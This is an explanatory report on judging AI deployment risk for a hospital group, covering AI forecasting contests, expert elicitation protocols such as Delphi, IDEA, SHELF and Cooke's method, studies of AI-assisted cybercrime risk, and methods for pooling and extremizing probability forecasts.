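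Other contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and machines the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A 20-point gap therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point gap means about 0.3% lower.

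Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer contest. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026.

The best AI systems now seem to forecast short-term public events about as well as skilled people do. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment objects that Metaculus's professionals are not its own superforecasters, who work in teams. But Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the professionals in the spring contest could see and discuss each other's forecasts, and their lead over the bots was not significant in that contest either. Good Judgment's own teams have not been tested against the latest systems.

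AI systems may still be unable to answer the hospital group's questions. To learn how much letting the note-taker place orders would raise the risk of wrong doses, the group needs a forecast of what its own decision would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, meaning questions about what will happen if something else does. Their ability to forecast causes and distant events is largely unproven. Like people, they have also underestimated AI progress.

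### The automated risk dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute cites its ForecastBench result as a reason to take AI forecasts of catastrophe seriously. In September 2026, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that shows the median forecast of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. At launch, the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. Human experts who answered a similar question a few months earlier gave 0.3% and 2%.

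Nobody can score the 2050 forecasts for decades, and success on short-term questions is weak evidence that they are accurate. The four models' forecasts also varied widely, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The dashboard uses the models with the highest scores on an index of AI capabilities, so the median could jump when a new model replaces an old one, even if the risk hasn't changed. A regulator couldn't use the headline figures to decide which deployment to inspect, but it could use the dashboard to follow how leading models' forecasts change, provided it also checks whether the set of models has changed.

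### How many people to ask

Averaging several people's answers reduces error only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each respondent's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a shared part with variance ρσ² and a personal part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n answers divides the variance of the personal part by n but leaves the shared part unchanged:

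variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The panel is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number, m, of independent people:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ten respondents have all read the same vendor's report and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent respondents. Adding more respondents of the same kind cannot raise this number above 2. With a correlation of 0.2, ten respondents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and the limit is 5.

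Choosing people who rely on different sources helps more than adding people. Suppose five of ten people rely on vendors' documents and five on experience of the wards. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups, the ten are worth 3.3 independent people. They would be worth 1.8 if the correlation were 0.5 among all ten.

A less accurate respondent can be more useful than a more accurate one if their errors are less correlated with those of the people already asked. Suppose a safety officer's estimates have a typical error of 10 percentage points. Averaging them with an equally accurate colleague's estimates reduces the error to 9.5 points if the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging them instead with the estimates of a nurse whose typical error is 15 points reduces it to 9.0 points if her errors are uncorrelated with the officer's.

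Simulated panels are especially prone to shared error. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 points when one model played different expert roles, and by 4.8 points when different models played the same role. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's reasoning, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A user who saw only one model's panel would think the experts almost agreed. The risk dashboard uses four models, but they come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share more errors than models from four different companies would.

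Even models from different companies can make the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz asked about the size of ransom payments, using a briefing that said 30% of victims paid a ransom and that those victims paid $550,000. The question was about only the victims who paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Clearer wording closed most of the gap between the simulated and human experts' answers.

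A larger panel can do worse if the extra members are less accurate. In Metaculus's summer contest, the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

Asking more people helps more with finding faults than with estimating a probability. If each member of staff has a 10% chance of having noticed a particular fault, and they notice things independently, the chance that at least one of them has noticed it is 65% with ten people and 96% with 30. The group could therefore ask staff on every ward and shift what they have seen, and ask a smaller panel whose members draw on varied sources for probabilities.

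## Running the elicitation

An elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements that can later be combined and scored, and it has to suit the person answering. A nurse may know that the triage tool performs poorly with breathless patients but have no idea whether the chance of it being withdrawn is 2% or 20%. If the hospital group asks her for a percentage, she will probably guess, and the group may never hear about the breathless patients. Staff can instead describe events and compare tools they have used, and a smaller panel can turn their reports into probabilities.

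### Interviews about specific incidents

An incident interview starts from one event, such as the last time the nurse ignored a triage score, because "Is the tool safe?" is too general to get a useful answer. The interviewer asks her to tell the story from start to finish, then goes back over it slowly, asking what she noticed first, what she expected to happen next, what a nurse in her first week would have missed, and what would have made her trust the score. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter also used specific cases to identify the signs of infection in newborn babies.

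The interviewer is looking for a sign that somebody else could check from a checklist, such as "the score stayed the same after the patient's oxygen level fell" rather than "the tool felt off". The group could then search the logs of all its emergency departments for scores that didn't change when a vital sign did, and count how often patients came to harm afterwards.

Relying on memory makes these interviews less reliable. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) explains that people asked for a probability often judge how easily they can recall or imagine an example instead, which is called availability bias. The interviewer should also ask about ordinary cases picked at random from the logs, because a warning sign is of little use if it is just as common when nothing goes wrong.

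### Imagining that the tool has failed

In a premortem, people imagine a future failure and explain how it happened. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. The staff of an emergency department might be told: "It is January 2029, and we have just withdrawn the triage tool because it harmed patients. Write down how it happened." Everyone writes alone for a few minutes before anyone speaks. A junior nurse may find it easier to voice a doubt this way, because she is answering a question rather than criticising a tool her manager likes.

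One person might write that a vendor update changed how the tool treats missing readings, and another that night staff stopped checking its scores. Each answer suggests something to record or watch for. The number of answers is a poor measure of risk, because 12 people who know a tool well will think of more ways it could fail than 2 people who hardly use it.

The group should not ask for probabilities straight after a premortem. A failure that someone has just described in detail is easy to imagine, so it will seem more likely than it did before. Collecting the probabilities before the premortem, or from people who did not take part in it, is safer.

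Premortems are most useful for harms that have no history, because people must first think of them. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* describes a related exercise on AI, national security and the enhancement of human performance. The organisers recruited 33 people from eight countries and asked them for issues that were novel, plausible and high-impact. The participants scored the issues privately, discussed them, and scored them again. A hospital group could score its premortem answers in the same two rounds to decide which ones belong on the checklist.

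### Comparing two tools at a time

Many people who can't put a number on a risk can still say which of two tools worries them more. The question should use the defined harm event: "Which of these two are we more likely to withdraw in the next two years because it harmed patients?" Otherwise one nurse will judge the tools by how often they fail and another by how badly.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. Each tool i has a positive score sᵢ, and the chance that a respondent picks tool i over tool j as the riskier one is:

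P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose six nurses each compare three tools:

| Comparison | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Triage tool or scan reader | 4 | 2 |
| Triage tool or note-taker | 5 | 1 |
| Scan reader or note-taker | 4 | 2 |

The triage tool has 9 votes in total, the scan reader 6 and the note-taker 3. The best-fitting scores are those for which the formula predicts exactly these totals. To find them, give every tool a score of 1, then repeatedly replace each score with:

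new sᵢ = votes for i / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)]

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times respondents compared tools i and j. In the first step, the triage tool's score becomes 9/(6/2 + 6/2) = 1.5, the scan reader's stays at 1 and the note-taker's falls to 0.5. After enough steps the scores stop changing. With the scan reader's score fixed at 1, they are 2.13 for the triage tool and 0.47 for the note-taker. These scores imply that 68% of nurses would pick the triage tool over the scan reader and 82% over the note-taker, close to the 67% and 83% who did.

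The scores describe the nurses' opinions, so 2.13 doesn't mean the triage tool is about twice as likely to be withdrawn as the scan reader. Six nurses are also too few to establish the order of the two tools. If each nurse had chosen at random, they would have split 4 to 2 or more unevenly 69% of the time.

A group with 100 tools has 4,950 possible pairs, but the method needs only a small fraction of them. Each nurse should compare only tools she has used. But the comparisons must connect all the tools. If nobody has used tools from both the northern and the southern hospitals, the formula can't place the two sets on one scale. It also fails for a tool that wins every comparison, because the tool's score grows without limit. Analysts can avoid this by adding half a vote to each side of every pair.

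Circular answers are worth examining. If a nurse ranks the triage tool above the scan reader, the scan reader above the note-taker, and the note-taker above the triage tool, she may be guessing, or she may be judging one pair by severity and another by frequency.

### Making honest answers easier

A ward manager might play down the faults of her own triage tool, but she has less reason to do so for a tool on another ward. The group can therefore ask managers to rate one another's tools and leave out each manager's rating of her own. The self-ratings are still useful for comparison. If managers give their own tools an average risk of 2 out of 10 and colleagues give the same tools a 4, either the managers are protecting their tools or their colleagues don't know the tools well. Inspecting a few of the disputed tools would show which.

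Managers might still favour their friends, as the business owners in Maharashtra did. Ranking the tools discourages this more than rating each one separately, because moving a friend's tool down the list pushes another tool up.

The group can also reduce what people lose by being frank. If it promises to replace any withdrawn tool with one that saves as much time, the manager has less to lose by criticising one. If someone outside the hospital collects the answers and reports only totals, a nurse can criticise a tool without her manager knowing.

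Soares and colleagues point out that even people without a conflict of interest tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe and to overestimate the chance of outcomes they want. Anonymity won't correct these biases, but asking everyone to write down the best evidence against their own answer might.

### Asking a panel for probabilities

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports that organisations often collect expert estimates through informal and largely untested methods, despite evidence that structured methods improve the estimates. Structured protocols differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and in whether the final answer comes from the group or from a formula.

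The group should ask experts about something countable, whichever protocol it chooses. "What is the probability that we will withdraw the triage tool?" is hard to answer with a range, because the tool will either be withdrawn or not. A better question is "Of 100 triage tools like ours, how many would hospitals withdraw within two years because they harmed patients?" At least in principle, this has a true answer that an expert's range can contain or miss.

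#### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts fill in a questionnaire alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. The organisers may repeat this several times. Anonymity keeps a senior consultant from swaying the others by rank. The classic version continues until the experts reach a consensus, but Soares and colleagues report that studies have defined consensus as anything from 51% to 80% agreement.

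The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and averaging the final answers. Researchers used it to ask three melanoma specialists what share of patients with one advanced form of the disease would develop certain secondary tumours within a set time. The specialists answered, read each other's anonymous estimates and reasons, and answered again.

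In practice, experts may not complete the second round. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people. The experts completed a survey, discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting, and could then change their ratings. None of them went back to the survey, though they had often explained during the meeting how they would change their answers. A hospital group should have people enter their revised answers before the meeting ends.

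#### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) presents it as a combination of the most valuable steps from earlier protocols. At the hospital group it would work like this:

1. Each panel member reads the same file on the triage tool and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible answer, the highest plausible answer, a best guess, and how confident they are, as a percentage, that the truth lies between the first two.
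2. A facilitator shows everyone's answers without names. The panel discusses the reasons for the highest and lowest answers, shares evidence and checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way.
3. Each member privately gives the four numbers again.
4. The facilitator combines the second set of answers with a formula.

The panel never has to agree. Asking for the two extremes first encourages people to consider how the answer could be very low or very high before they settle on a best guess. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used IDEA to judge whether published social science findings would hold up, describes the range questions as a way to reduce overconfidence. It also cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average, so the group shouldn't simply adopt its most confident member's answer.

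Because people choose their own level of confidence, their ranges aren't directly comparable. The facilitator can rescale them all to a common level, such as 90%, by stretching each side of the range in proportion:

new lowest = best − (best − lowest) × 90/confidence

new highest = best + (highest − best) × 90/confidence

Suppose a panel member's best guess is that hospitals would withdraw 5 tools in 100, and she is 70% confident that the number is between 2 and 12. To get her 90% range, multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/70. The new range is about 1.1 (5 − 3 × 90/70) to 14 (5 + 7 × 90/70) tools in 100.

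Stretching the range is convenient but has no deeper justification. If she had been only 50% confident, the lower end would have been −0.4%, and the facilitator would have had to cut it off at zero. Stretching also assumes that her stated confidence is accurate, and the only way to check whether her 70% ranges contain the truth 70% of the time is to ask her a series of questions with known answers.

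#### SHELF

In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, an experienced facilitator first questions each expert separately. The experts then meet, usually in person, and try to agree on a single set of probabilities. If they can't, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views.

Soares and colleagues describe a new cell therapy for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trial was too short to show long-term survival, so researchers asked clinicians to estimate it in a web application that plotted their estimates next to the trial's survival curve. The clinicians answered individually and then agreed on joint estimates in a meeting. A hospital group could similarly plot when its older AI tools were withdrawn and ask a panel to extend the curve for a new one.

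SHELF produces an answer that the whole panel has discussed and can explain. The method also depends heavily on the facilitator. Baret and colleagues list what the job involves, including keeping one's own views out of the discussion, involving every expert and not closing a topic too early.

#### Cooke's method

In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, each expert answers the real questions along with test questions whose answers only the organisers know. The organisers score each expert on how well their stated probabilities match the true answers and how narrow their ranges are. Narrowness counts because an expert who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong but provides no useful information. Experts with better scores get more weight in the final average.

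Soares and colleagues describe one study in which researchers wanted forecasts of how often bacteria would resist particular antibiotics. Their ten test questions were about the same resistance rates in past periods. The hospital group could ask its panel how many faults staff logged for each scan reader last quarter, as long as nobody on the panel had seen the log.

| Protocol | Do the experts talk? | Where the final answer comes from | Main weakness |
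|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Classic version: no, they see only summaries | Convergence over several rounds, or an average | Misunderstandings can go unnoticed |
| IDEA | Yes, between two private rounds | A formula | Needs a meeting and a second round of answers |
| SHELF | Yes, at length | Agreement within the group | Pressure to agree |
| Cooke's method | Not necessarily | An average weighted by test scores | Needs good test questions |

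Baret and colleagues suggest that formulas suit large panels and long lists of questions, while discussion suits small or mixed panels and complex questions. A panel on the triage tool would probably be small and mixed, and the question is unfamiliar, so discussion should help. But its members would include doctors and managers of very different rank, which is a reason to keep their final answers private. IDEA allows the panel to discuss the question and then give final answers privately.

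### Whether to give better performers more weight

It seems right to give better experts more weight, but it is hard to identify them from a few test questions. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and another's only 70% of the time. With ten test questions, the worse expert will get at least as many right as the better one about 19% of the time, and the weights will then favour the worse expert or fail to separate the two.

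The test questions also have to measure the right skill. Past resistance rates closely resemble future ones, so a test on them is relevant. Nobody has a large enough set of past AI withdrawals to test people on, so the hospital group would have to use something more common, such as logged faults. Someone good at estimating fault counts may know little about which faults lead to harm.

Supporters and sceptics of Cooke's method can easily end up arguing about different comparisons, because the result depends on which questions are used for scoring. Performance weights have an advantage on the questions used to set them. Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which researchers use some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the weighted and unweighted averages. Hemming's *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* cites a 2017 paper by Colson and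 Cooke on this approach. But even cross-validation uses only test questions, so better scores for performance weights would not show that they improve the answers to the real questions.

Baret and colleagues warn that performance weights are hard to validate and may alienate experts. A consultant who gives up two afternoons and then learns that her answers received almost no weight may decline the next invitation.

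The protocols reflect this disagreement. Cooke's method relies on unequal weights, IDEA allows them, and a protocol from Britain's Medical Research Council uses equal weights as standard, with other weights optional. Equal weights are the more sensible default for AI deployments until someone has good test questions. The group can calculate both averages anyway, and it doesn't need to choose between them if the same 15 tools rank highest in both.

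### Estimating the risk from AI-assisted hacking

Researchers, mostly from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, have used IDEA to estimate how much AI would help cybercriminals. Their question is about misuse of a model, while the hospital group's is about which deployment will fail, but the cybercrime panels still show what happens when experts try to quantify a new kind of AI risk.

#### The pilot

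In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wanted to translate scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench into the probability of a real event. They described a criminal group trying to develop and deploy malware against a large company, and told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure that came from professional forecasters in an earlier study.

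The experts then looked at five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest task their AI could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

The team invited 20 experts and 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and the team excluded two more who had misinterpreted the question. The remaining five gave a full set of usable answers.

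On average, the experts thought the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide largely because the experts worked in two separate groups that reached different conclusions. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that a contest task is a neat, isolated puzzle, while real attacks are messy and using AI well is a rare skill.

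Murray and colleagues recognise that more contest scores would not settle this argument. They recommend trials that directly measure how much AI helps people with a real task, as the laboratory trial with novices did.

#### The December 2025 models

The much more ambitious follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities of several steps.

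The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. The human experts answered in their own time, discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

One model with ten factors required 50 estimates from each expert, because each factor needed an estimate for five levels of AI capability. Every estimate consisted of the four IDEA numbers, so a full round required 200 numbers per expert, plus written reasons. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work. To reduce this burden, they leave out factors that AI could hardly change, such as steps that already succeed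 at least 85% of the time.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may reflect real uncertainty, but estimates of probabilities also have less room to differ because they can't exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, as one might expect if they knew that well-informed colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and this distance varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore about equally sure of their answers whether they were close to the group or far from it. This doesn't show that they were wrong, since the whole group could have been far from the truth.

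Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert estimated the risk with AI at only a third of the risk without it. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of capability. Fatigue could explain both, although the second expert may really have thought capability made no difference to that factor.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. In future work, they would break down the most complicated questions further, estimate rare but extreme damage separately, and have several experts build the starting model independently. They also hope to register predictions before new trials of AI assistance so that they can score the predictions against the results.

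The hospital group would run into the same limits on people's time, since four numbers for each of 100 tools is 400 numbers per round. It could use its checklist to rank the tools and ask the panel only about the 20 nearest the cut-off for inspection, which would reduce the total to 80.

### Recognising a bad elicitation

#### Vague questions

During the pilot workshop, the experts kept asking for details, such as how well the company defends itself, how long the criminals have, and whether the AI can solve the task every time or only once. Different experts had been answering slightly different questions. A large change after a short discussion is the clearest sign of this problem. One expert first put the chance of success with the weakest AI at 75%, then reduced it to 30% a few minutes later. New evidence could hardly account for such a large change, so the expert had probably understood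 the question differently at first.

The easiest remedy for an unclear question is to ask two or three people beforehand to explain in their own words what it means. Murray and colleagues concluded that their scenario needed much more detail and that the experts needed more time with it.

#### Anchoring on a figure

Anchoring means giving an estimate too close to a number one has already seen. The pilot's experts all saw the 25% baseline, and some of their first answers were 25.1% and 25.5%. Nobody can estimate a criminal's success to a tenth of a percentage point, so these experts were clearly starting from 25% and adding a little. They may have been right if they thought a weak AI would hardly help. The order of the tasks could have had a similar effect. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because each task was harder than the last.

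Showing the panel a base rate is better than hiding it, because people who don't see it tend to neglect it. The group could measure how much the figure affects the answers. Suppose a random half of a large panel saw the 5% recall rate for all AI medical devices, and the other half saw the 18% rate for haematology devices. If their average answers for a new blood analyser differed by 10 points, about three-quarters of the 13-point difference between the two rates would have carried over, and the panel would be adding little judgement of its own.

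Murray and colleagues tried something similar on one expert reviewing their starting estimates. They falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities, together with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and a blatant error is easier to spot than a moderately wrong figure. A reviewer who objects to everything would also catch every false estimate, so the result is more impressive if he accepted most of the nine genuine ones.

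#### False agreement

People in a discussion can move closer together without moving closer to the truth. The pilot's published answers show how this might look. These are the average estimates for the first four tasks, before and after discussion:

| Fastest human time for the task | Group A, before → after | Group B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
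| 123 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |

On the fourth task, Group A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. The two remaining members of Group B started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Each group looked more certain after the discussion, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. If the team had convened only one group, it would have reported close agreement on either about 58% (Group A) or 33% (Group B).

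By then, one group had only three people and the other had only two, and the gap narrowed slightly on the second and third tasks, so the pattern could be chance. Still, the team could see the disagreement only because it had split the panel. A hospital group with eight panel members could do the same by running two discussions of four. It should be suspicious if people change their numbers without giving a new reason.

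#### Decomposition that multiplies errors

Splitting a risk into steps makes each question easier and shows where a safeguard would help most. However, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a list of steps inevitably misses some of the ways harm can happen, and that experts may imagine different versions of the same step. Errors in the estimates for each step also multiply when the estimates are combined.

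Suppose a panel estimates that the note-taker records a wrong dose in 1% of notes, that the doctor misses 20% of these errors, that the pharmacist misses 20% of the remaining errors, and that half of the errors that get through harm the patient. The risk per note is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If each of the four estimates is 1.5 times the true value, the result is 1.5⁴, or about 5, times the true risk. Overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out, but a panel that is too pessimistic about one step is likely to be too pessimistic about the others.

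The steps may also depend on each other. A wrong dose that looks plausible enough to fool the doctor may fool the pharmacist too. If the pharmacist misses 60% of the errors the doctor missed, the risk is three times as high. The question must therefore be "Of the errors the doctor misses, what share will the pharmacist miss?" In the December models, the question for each step is how likely it is to succeed if the previous step succeeded.

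In those models, modest differences between estimates can also multiply into a large one. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. Three factors that are each 55% lower are enough to produce such a gap, because 0.45³ is about 1/11.

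The same arithmetic makes it hard to be confident in a long argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that level for judgements about the future. The requirement is less severe if several independent arguments support the same claim.

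The group can check the total by estimating it another way. If the note-takers have already written 60,000 notes, a risk of 1 in 5,000 implies about 12 harmed patients. If a careful search of the records finds none, at least one of the four steps is probably wrong. If no such count exists, the group can ask some panel members to estimate the total before they see the steps, then compare their estimates with the total calculated from the steps.

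### Keeping a record

Readers can't see any of these faults in a final average. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that advises on which treatments the NHS in England should fund. Companies used some form of expert elicitation in 23 of them, and the reviewers counted 173 figures that relied on it. Only four of the appraisals gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire or a transcript.

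The hospital group should keep the exact wording of each question, the figures it showed the panel, and the experts' answers and reasons from both rounds. It should also record who dropped out and whose answers it excluded. If the panel's forecasts are poor, the group will need this record to tell whether the experts lacked knowledge or it questioned them badly.

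## Combining judgements with each other and with the model

After an elicitation, the hospital group may have five panel members' probabilities for the triage tool, a nurse's warning about it and a statistical forecast. It needs to combine these into one figure before it can rank the tool against the other 99.

### Pooling five forecasts

Suppose the panel members put the chance of withdrawal within two years at 2%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The group could take the mean or the median. It could also convert each probability p into log-odds, average those, and convert the result back into a probability:

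log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Another option, called extremizing, is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor a > 1, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. The table uses a = 1.5.

| Method | Calculation | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 51/5 | 10.2% |
| Median | Middle of the five | 5% |
| Average of log-odds | −13.06/5 = −2.61 | 6.8% |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 1.5 × −2.61 = −3.92 | 2% |

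The mean is the right choice when panel members have different situations in mind and only one of those situations will occur. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the two cities are equally likely to be meant, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. The triage panel might disagree because some members assumed that the vendor will replace the tool's underlying model and others assumed that it won't. The panel should then weight each forecast by the probability of the situation it assumes.

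The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the individual scores. If the group withdraws the triage tool, the mean scores 0.806 and the five members average 0.817. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.010 and 0.021. The average of log-odds can be worse than the members' average, and would score 0.868 after a withdrawal. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated forecasts by an AI system, averages log-odds anyway because this gave better results in practice. One advantage is that a failed run shifts the result less. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean falls to 86% but the average of log-odds only to 91%.

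When harm is rare, the mean of a panel's forecasts tends to be too high. Someone can overestimate a 2% risk by 30 percentage points but can't underestimate it by more than 2, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that the median avoids this problem. The median suits a panel in which somebody may have misread the question, because raising the highest forecast to 90% wouldn't change it. But if only one member knew about a serious fault, that member's much higher forecast would also have little effect on the median.

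Averaging log-odds reduces the influence of the 30% forecast without ignoring it, but it makes the result sensitive to very low forecasts. If the lowest forecast were 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean would barely change, but the average of log-odds would fall from 6.8% to 2.5%. A forecast of exactly 0% would make the calculation impossible.

### When to push the pooled forecast

Extremizing makes sense when panel members have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin for which every possible bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. That is correct if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the correct answer is 3/4, which no average of 2/3 and 2/3 can produce.

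Baron and colleagues add that people who know they lack information sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%, and that extremizing can undo this caution once the group has pooled its information. Extremizing improved forecasts of international events in their research. They later found cases where an extremizing factor below 1, which moves forecasts toward 50%, worked better, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme.

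The usual push away from 50% can be badly wrong for a rare harm. In the triage example, the average of log-odds gives 6.8%, so the panel considers the tool slightly riskier than the 5% base rate. Pushing this figure away from 50% reduces it to 2%, which makes the tool look unusually safe. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that the push should be away from the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the pooled forecast should go up. The same correction for the triage tool, whose base rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, gives:

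pooled log-odds = −2.94 + 1.5 × (−2.61 + 2.94) ≈ −2.45, or about 8%

Even this push may be a mistake if the panel members share most of their evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that shared information reduces the appropriate push and can even reverse it. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) finds, more encouragingly, that a small push is more likely to help than harm, but it measures the push from 50%, so we can learn little from the result about harms with a 5% base rate.

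Five people who have all read the same file on the triage tool probably share too much evidence to justify extremizing. Averaging their log-odds is a sensible default, with equal weights unless the group has good test questions. If the group later collects enough outcomes, it can use them to estimate the extremizing factor. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) uses a formula with only one number to estimate, which limits the danger of fitting it to chance.

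This factor doesn't affect the inspection list if the group applies it equally to every tool, because the probabilities change but their order stays the same. Switching from the mean to the median can change the order, because a single high forecast can raise the mean without raising the median.

### Adding a warning to a baseline

A warning is easier to combine with a baseline if the group knows how often staff give warnings about harmful and harmless tools. Suppose staff warn about 40% of the tools that the group later withdraws and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the update is a multiplication:

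odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

The 5% base rate corresponds to odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%. Counting tools gives the same answer. Of 100 tools, staff would on average warn about 2 of the 5 harmful ones and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones, so 2 of every 11.5 warnings, or about 17%, would concern harmful tools.

Silence from staff is also evidence, though weaker than a warning. Staff give no warning about 60% of harmful tools and 90% of harmless ones, so silence multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and lowers the risk from 5% to 3.4%.

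If nurses on two wards independently notice different problems with the same tool, the group can multiply the odds by 4 twice, which brings them to 0.84 and the risk to 46%. But two nurses on the same ward may both be reacting to the same bad night. Suppose that when one nurse warns about a tool, her colleague also warns about it 80% of the time if the tool is harmful and 60% of the time if it is harmless. The colleague's likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.6 = 1.3, and her warning raises the risk only from 17% to 22%. If she always repeats what the first nurse said, her warning doesn't change the risk.

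The group should therefore record the incident behind each warning and count each incident once. Tammet and colleagues recommend keeping similar records in automated reasoning systems, where two proofs may rest on the same uncertain premise. They show that when there are three or more proofs, one number per proof or per pair of proofs is not enough to correct for the overlap.

The base rate can also be counted twice by accident. Suppose each of the two independent nurses states a probability of 17% instead of just giving a warning. Both figures already include the 5% base rate, so the group has to divide one copy of it out:

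combined odds = 0.21 × 0.21 / 0.053 ≈ 0.84

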